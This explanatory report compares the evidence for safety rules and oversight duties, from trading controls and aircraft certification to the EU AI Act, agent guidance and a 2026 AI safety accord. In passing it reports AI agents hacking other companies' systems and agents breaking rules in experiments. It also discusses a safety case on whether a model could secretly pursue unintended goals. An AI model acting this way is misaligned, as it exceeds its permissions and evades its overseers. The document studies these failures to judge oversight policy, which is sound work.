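Some companies adopt safeguards by choice, and others because a law, regulator or agreement requires them. A company may ignore a rule, follow its wording without reducing the danger, or comply fully with a rule that does not work. Compliance records are therefore weak evidence of safety. Comparisons of accidents or injuries with and without a rule are much stronger evidence, but few exist.

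### Trading limits that a firm certifies itself

The US market access rule had applied to most brokers for about a year when Knight Capital failed in August 2012. It requires a broker to have controls that block orders above preset financial limits and orders that look like mistakes. The broker must review these controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. The SEC found that in 2012 Knight's chief executive certified only that the firm had processes for complying, not that its controls complied.

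A firm can also set a limit that is too high to be effective. In 2016 Merrill Lynch paid $12.5 million to settle SEC charges that its weak controls had led to market disruptions on at least 15 occasions. For one stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, Merrill's limit was 5 million shares per order.

These cases show that some firms broke the rule, but not how much it helped at other firms. Measuring that effect would require comparing the rates of erroneous orders before and after 2011, which the SEC's enforcement cases do not provide.

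### Aircraft certification after the 737 MAX

The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of its aircraft certification work. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress tightened this arrangement in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that operates a safety-critical function without a command from the crew, and how it can fail. Before the FAA delegates approval of a critical safety feature, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond.

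Both requirements address mistakes that Boeing made with MCAS, but fatal crashes are too rare to show quickly whether the reform works. If an aircraft type makes n flights without a fatal crash, the highest crash rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is about

upper limit = 3 / n

Showing that a new aircraft type has fewer than one fatal crash per 10 million flights would take about 30 million flights without a fatal crash. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each making four flights a day, would need about 20 years to fly that many.

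In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight because Boeing's workers had not refitted the four bolts that held it in place. Nobody died. The NTSB blamed Boeing's failure to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight, and also criticised the FAA's supervision of Boeing. A stricter review of the aircraft's design would not have found the missing bolts. The 2020 act also required the FAA to make manufacturers run safety management systems, which are formal processes for finding hazards and checking that the controls on them work. The FAA issued that rule in April 2024, three months after the accident.

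### Investigation, reporting and inspection

International aviation rules require countries to investigate accidents to prevent future ones, not to assign blame. In the United States, aircraft operators must notify the NTSB immediately of accidents and certain serious incidents. The NTSB is independent of the FAA and can recommend changes but not order them. The Department of Transportation must respond within 90 days to recommendations addressed to it. Recipients adopt roughly four in five recommendations, but adoption can be slow. The NTSB urged railways to install positive train control for decades before Congress required it.

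The number of lives saved by independent investigation is hard to measure because nearly every country with a large aviation industry has adopted it. Reporting rules have a clearer effect, which is to increase the number of incidents reported. In 2001 Denmark required air traffic controllers to report incidents and promised those who did confidentiality and freedom from punishment. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. This reflected more reporting rather than a sixtyfold increase in danger, so a rise in reports after such a law is very little evidence of a change in safety.

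Mandatory reporting can still make measurement possible later. NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of automated cars since 2021, and the study of Waymo's cars relied on those reports. AI laws have begun to require similar reports. California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", which include loss of control (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025). Such reports may reveal incidents that the existing catalogues miss, but regulators would also need figures on how much people use the models.

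The best evidence that an outside check makes a rule effective comes from ordinary workplaces. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) compared workplaces in dangerous industries that California's safety inspectors had chosen at random with similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by about 9% at the inspected workplaces and the cost of injuries fell by 26%, with no detectable loss of jobs. Most of the hazards were not automated systems, so the effect may not be the same size for those systems.

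### The EU's human oversight article

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes amendments up to July 2026, the supplier must enable supervisors to

- understand the system's abilities and limits and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
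- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- halt the system in a safe state, with a stop button or something similar.

These measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The article does not generally require a person to approve each action. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law may waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

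The article does not apply yet, because an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which had been due to start that August. The National Law Review lists critical infrastructure among the uses affected. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for these uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The earlier date would probably apply to an AI controller for the waterworks pump. For most of the listed uses, suppliers assess their own compliance, and national authorities can investigate and fine them.

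A supplier could formally meet some of these duties without making oversight effective. Warnings about automation bias had a limited effect in the flight experiments, and nobody could have pressed a stop button in time to save the data at PocketOS. Suppliers could show that oversight works by testing how many errors supervisors catch, and authorities could ask for the results, but the article sets no minimum catch rate.

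### Guidance for industrial plants and AI agents

In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries issued guidance that addresses industrial equipment more directly. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* covers the computers that control physical processes such as water treatment. It says language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for such processes, because they can invent information and may be too unreliable. It advises operators to first consider whether an established technology would do the job. If they use AI, they should limit its direct control of equipment unless a person is involved, and set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control.

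CISA and its partners also expect workers to lose manual skills, as Bainbridge predicted. They suggest that workers practise checking the AI's output against other sensors or their own senses. Under this guidance, an AI system at the waterworks would be allowed to predict when the pump will wear out, while a conventional device keeps the dose below 5. The guidance is voluntary, and nobody checks whether plants follow it.

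Singapore has guidance specifically for AI agents, announced in January in MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), revised in May after feedback from more than 60 companies, distinguishes an agent's authority from its autonomy. It advises companies to limit an agent's tools and access before deployment, introduce the agent gradually, and require approval for high-stakes or irreversible steps. IMDA considers it impractical at scale for people to continuously oversee everything agents do.

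Stix and colleagues give a good reason to begin with limits: a company can already decide where to use a system, which tools it has and what it may do with them, while researchers do not yet understand well how a model's abilities and tendencies contribute to a loss of control. They add that ordinary malfunctions might still occur even if developers succeeded in giving AI the right goals.

The Singapore framework also recommends checking the supervisors, for instance by monitoring how often they override an agent and how quickly they respond. Like acceptance rates for approval prompts, these figures do not show how many errors supervisors catch. Inserting a harmless imitation of a dangerous command, as Anthropic did with its testers, would measure that directly.

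### Whether oversight duties make failures worse

Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy, argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials be free to overrule an algorithm, and some demand "meaningful" human involvement. Green concludes from the experimental evidence that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect. As a result, he argues, the policies give agencies a reason to adopt flawed systems they might otherwise reject, and let agencies and suppliers shift responsibility to the people who operate the systems.

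Requiring human review could increase harm by legitimising a flawed system. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agency would accept an error rate of at most 0.5% from an unsupervised system, but up to 2% if officials reviewed each decision. If the officials catch 60% of the errors in a system with a 2% error rate, 0.8% of cases still end in harm, compared with at most 0.5% without review. The officials would have to catch at least 75% of the errors to keep harm at or below 0.5%.

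The Uber crash is a real case in which a supervisor was blamed. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, but they charged the operator in 2020, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She did bear blame, but the NTSB had also faulted Uber's supervision of its operators.

Defenders of oversight duties can point to the evidence that better displays help supervisors catch more errors. A law can also make the supplier responsible, as Article 14 does by requiring a system that people can oversee effectively. Abolishing the duty without a substitute could mean that nobody has the power to reverse a decision that harms someone.

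These replies support well-designed oversight more than a bare requirement to have a person present. Even a supporter of the EU's approach might accept the warning in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that human oversight is not a panacea. Green still wants algorithms checked. He would have agencies justify using an algorithm at all, give evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the algorithm. This moves the check earlier, when there is time to think. But it still depends on institutions that may fail, as the FAA's certification of the 737 MAX did. The policies he studied also concerned government decisions rather than industrial plants or aircraft.

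### When the rule keeps a worse decision-maker in charge

An opposite worry is that mandatory approval slows useful automation, or gives the final decision to a person who performs worse than the machine. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND (2017) simulated different dates for allowing automated cars on the road. In nearly all their scenarios, allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver saved more lives than waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. But Kalra and Groves assumed that regulators know how safe the cars are, which takes many miles of driving to establish.

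The worry is strongest where a machine is already more accurate than the people who would check it, because their involvement then tends to lower average performance. A rule can also outlast the conditions that justified it, because models improve within months while legislators may take years to change a law.

Laws can require checks other than a human veto. After the Überlingen collision, the international aviation authority made clear that pilots must follow their collision avoidance system even when a controller tells them otherwise. That rule gives the system priority in one narrow decision, where it performs better than people, and leaves the rest of the flight to the crew. A similar rule for AI agents might require a company to use whichever check, human or automatic, catches more errors in a test. The test would also need to count the correct actions that a check blocks, because otherwise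 companies could pass it with a check that blocks nearly everything.

### What AI companies have promised

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI). The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) links the accord to growing scrutiny after OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their agents had hacked into other companies' systems.

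*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems. The accord creates no legal requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding.

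The companies set dates for these steps in December. They are to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies will only "aim" to have the board committees meet by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

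How a company chooses and pays its auditor may matter as much as whether it has one. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested this on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant, and the factories reduced their pollution. Under the accord, each AI company hires its own auditor. Auditing a model is also harder than measuring factory emissions, because there is no agreed instrument or limit.

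Microsoft, which is not among the six, has instead drafted a Humanist AI Code of Conduct that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, THE Journal reported in September 2026. Models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around a rule. The second requirement addresses the dead ends that led many agents to break rules in experiments. However, the code is a set of instructions to the model, so it does not check what the model does. Microsoft has not yet used the draft in training and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

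### Testing a model and assuring the company that runs it

An auditor can examine a model, the company that runs it, or both. A dispute over a safety case from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, shows why the choice matters. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Google DeepMind argued that its 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. In outline, the argument is

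severe harm → (stealth and situational awareness)

not (stealth and situational awareness)

therefore no severe harm

Stealth here means hiding actions as well as the most skilled humans can, and situational awareness means the model understands its own position and surroundings. Google DeepMind supported the second line by testing the model on tasks that require these abilities.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six people, who each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They found that the safety case had not proven its first claim, that a model would need stealth to cause severe harm. They pointed to CrowdStrike and Knight Capital, where people caused enormous losses without hiding anything, because they had privileged access and ordinary controls failed. If severe harm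 does not require stealth, testing a model for stealth cannot rule out such harm.

Knight is the weaker example because its loss was well below the $1 billion threshold the reviewers used for severe harm. CrowdStrike's update caused estimated losses of at least $2 billion in Britain alone. Google DeepMind could also reply that its argument concerned hidden goals, not accidents. But the reviewers found the argument's intended scope unclear and noted that ordinary unreliability could also cause severe harm.

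Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues also argue that tests of a product cannot justify using it where failure would be severe. A test describes one model at one time, and the developer keeps trying to make its models more capable. Someone must also assess how the company finds hazards, controls changes and supervises use. The safety case did not describe the human oversight in detail, or say whether "internal deployment" meant one team or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

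In two earlier accidents, the organisation was the weak point. Knight's new trading software could have passed a test, but Knight had no reliable process for confirming that every server had it. Boeing's approved design included the bolts that its workers left out. But a well-run company may still release a model that misreads its task, and only tests of the model would detect that.

The reviewers judged the safety case by the standard for releasing a model, although the safety case may have been only a research exercise. They also had little contact with Google DeepMind. Their work shows that outsiders can find serious gaps in a safety argument. Nobody has measured whether companies that submit to such reviews have fewer failures.

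### Rules with measured effects

| Rule or programme | What it requires | Who checks | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random workplace inspections, California | Employers meet safety standards | State inspectors | Measured: about 9% fewer injuries |
| Reformed pollution audits, Gujarat | Independently assigned auditors measure emissions | Auditors, with repeat measurements | Measured: more honest reports and less pollution |
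| US market access rule | Brokers block excessive and erroneous orders | Chief executives and the SEC | Compliance only |
| US aircraft certification reform | Manufacturers disclose automatic systems | FAA | Compliance only |
| Accident investigation and reporting | Operators report accidents, and independent bodies find causes | Investigators and regulators | Compliance only |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Suppliers make effective oversight possible | Mostly suppliers, then national authorities | None yet |
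| Guidance on industrial AI and on agents | Organisations limit AI's control and plan for failure | Nobody outside the organisation | None yet |
| White House accord | Companies monitor models and hire auditors | Internal teams, auditors and boards | None yet |
| Microsoft's draft code | Models put human control first | Microsoft | None yet |

The two programmes with measured effects did not involve automated systems. Both assigned inspectors or auditors at random, so researchers could separate the effect of the check from other differences. Regulators could do the same with AI by choosing at random which companies to audit first. Authorities could also make a weaker comparison using the EU's two starting dates, by comparing incidents in the uses that come under Article 14 in December 2027 with incidents in the products that come under it in August 2028. They would have to start recording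 incidents and how much the systems are used before the first date.
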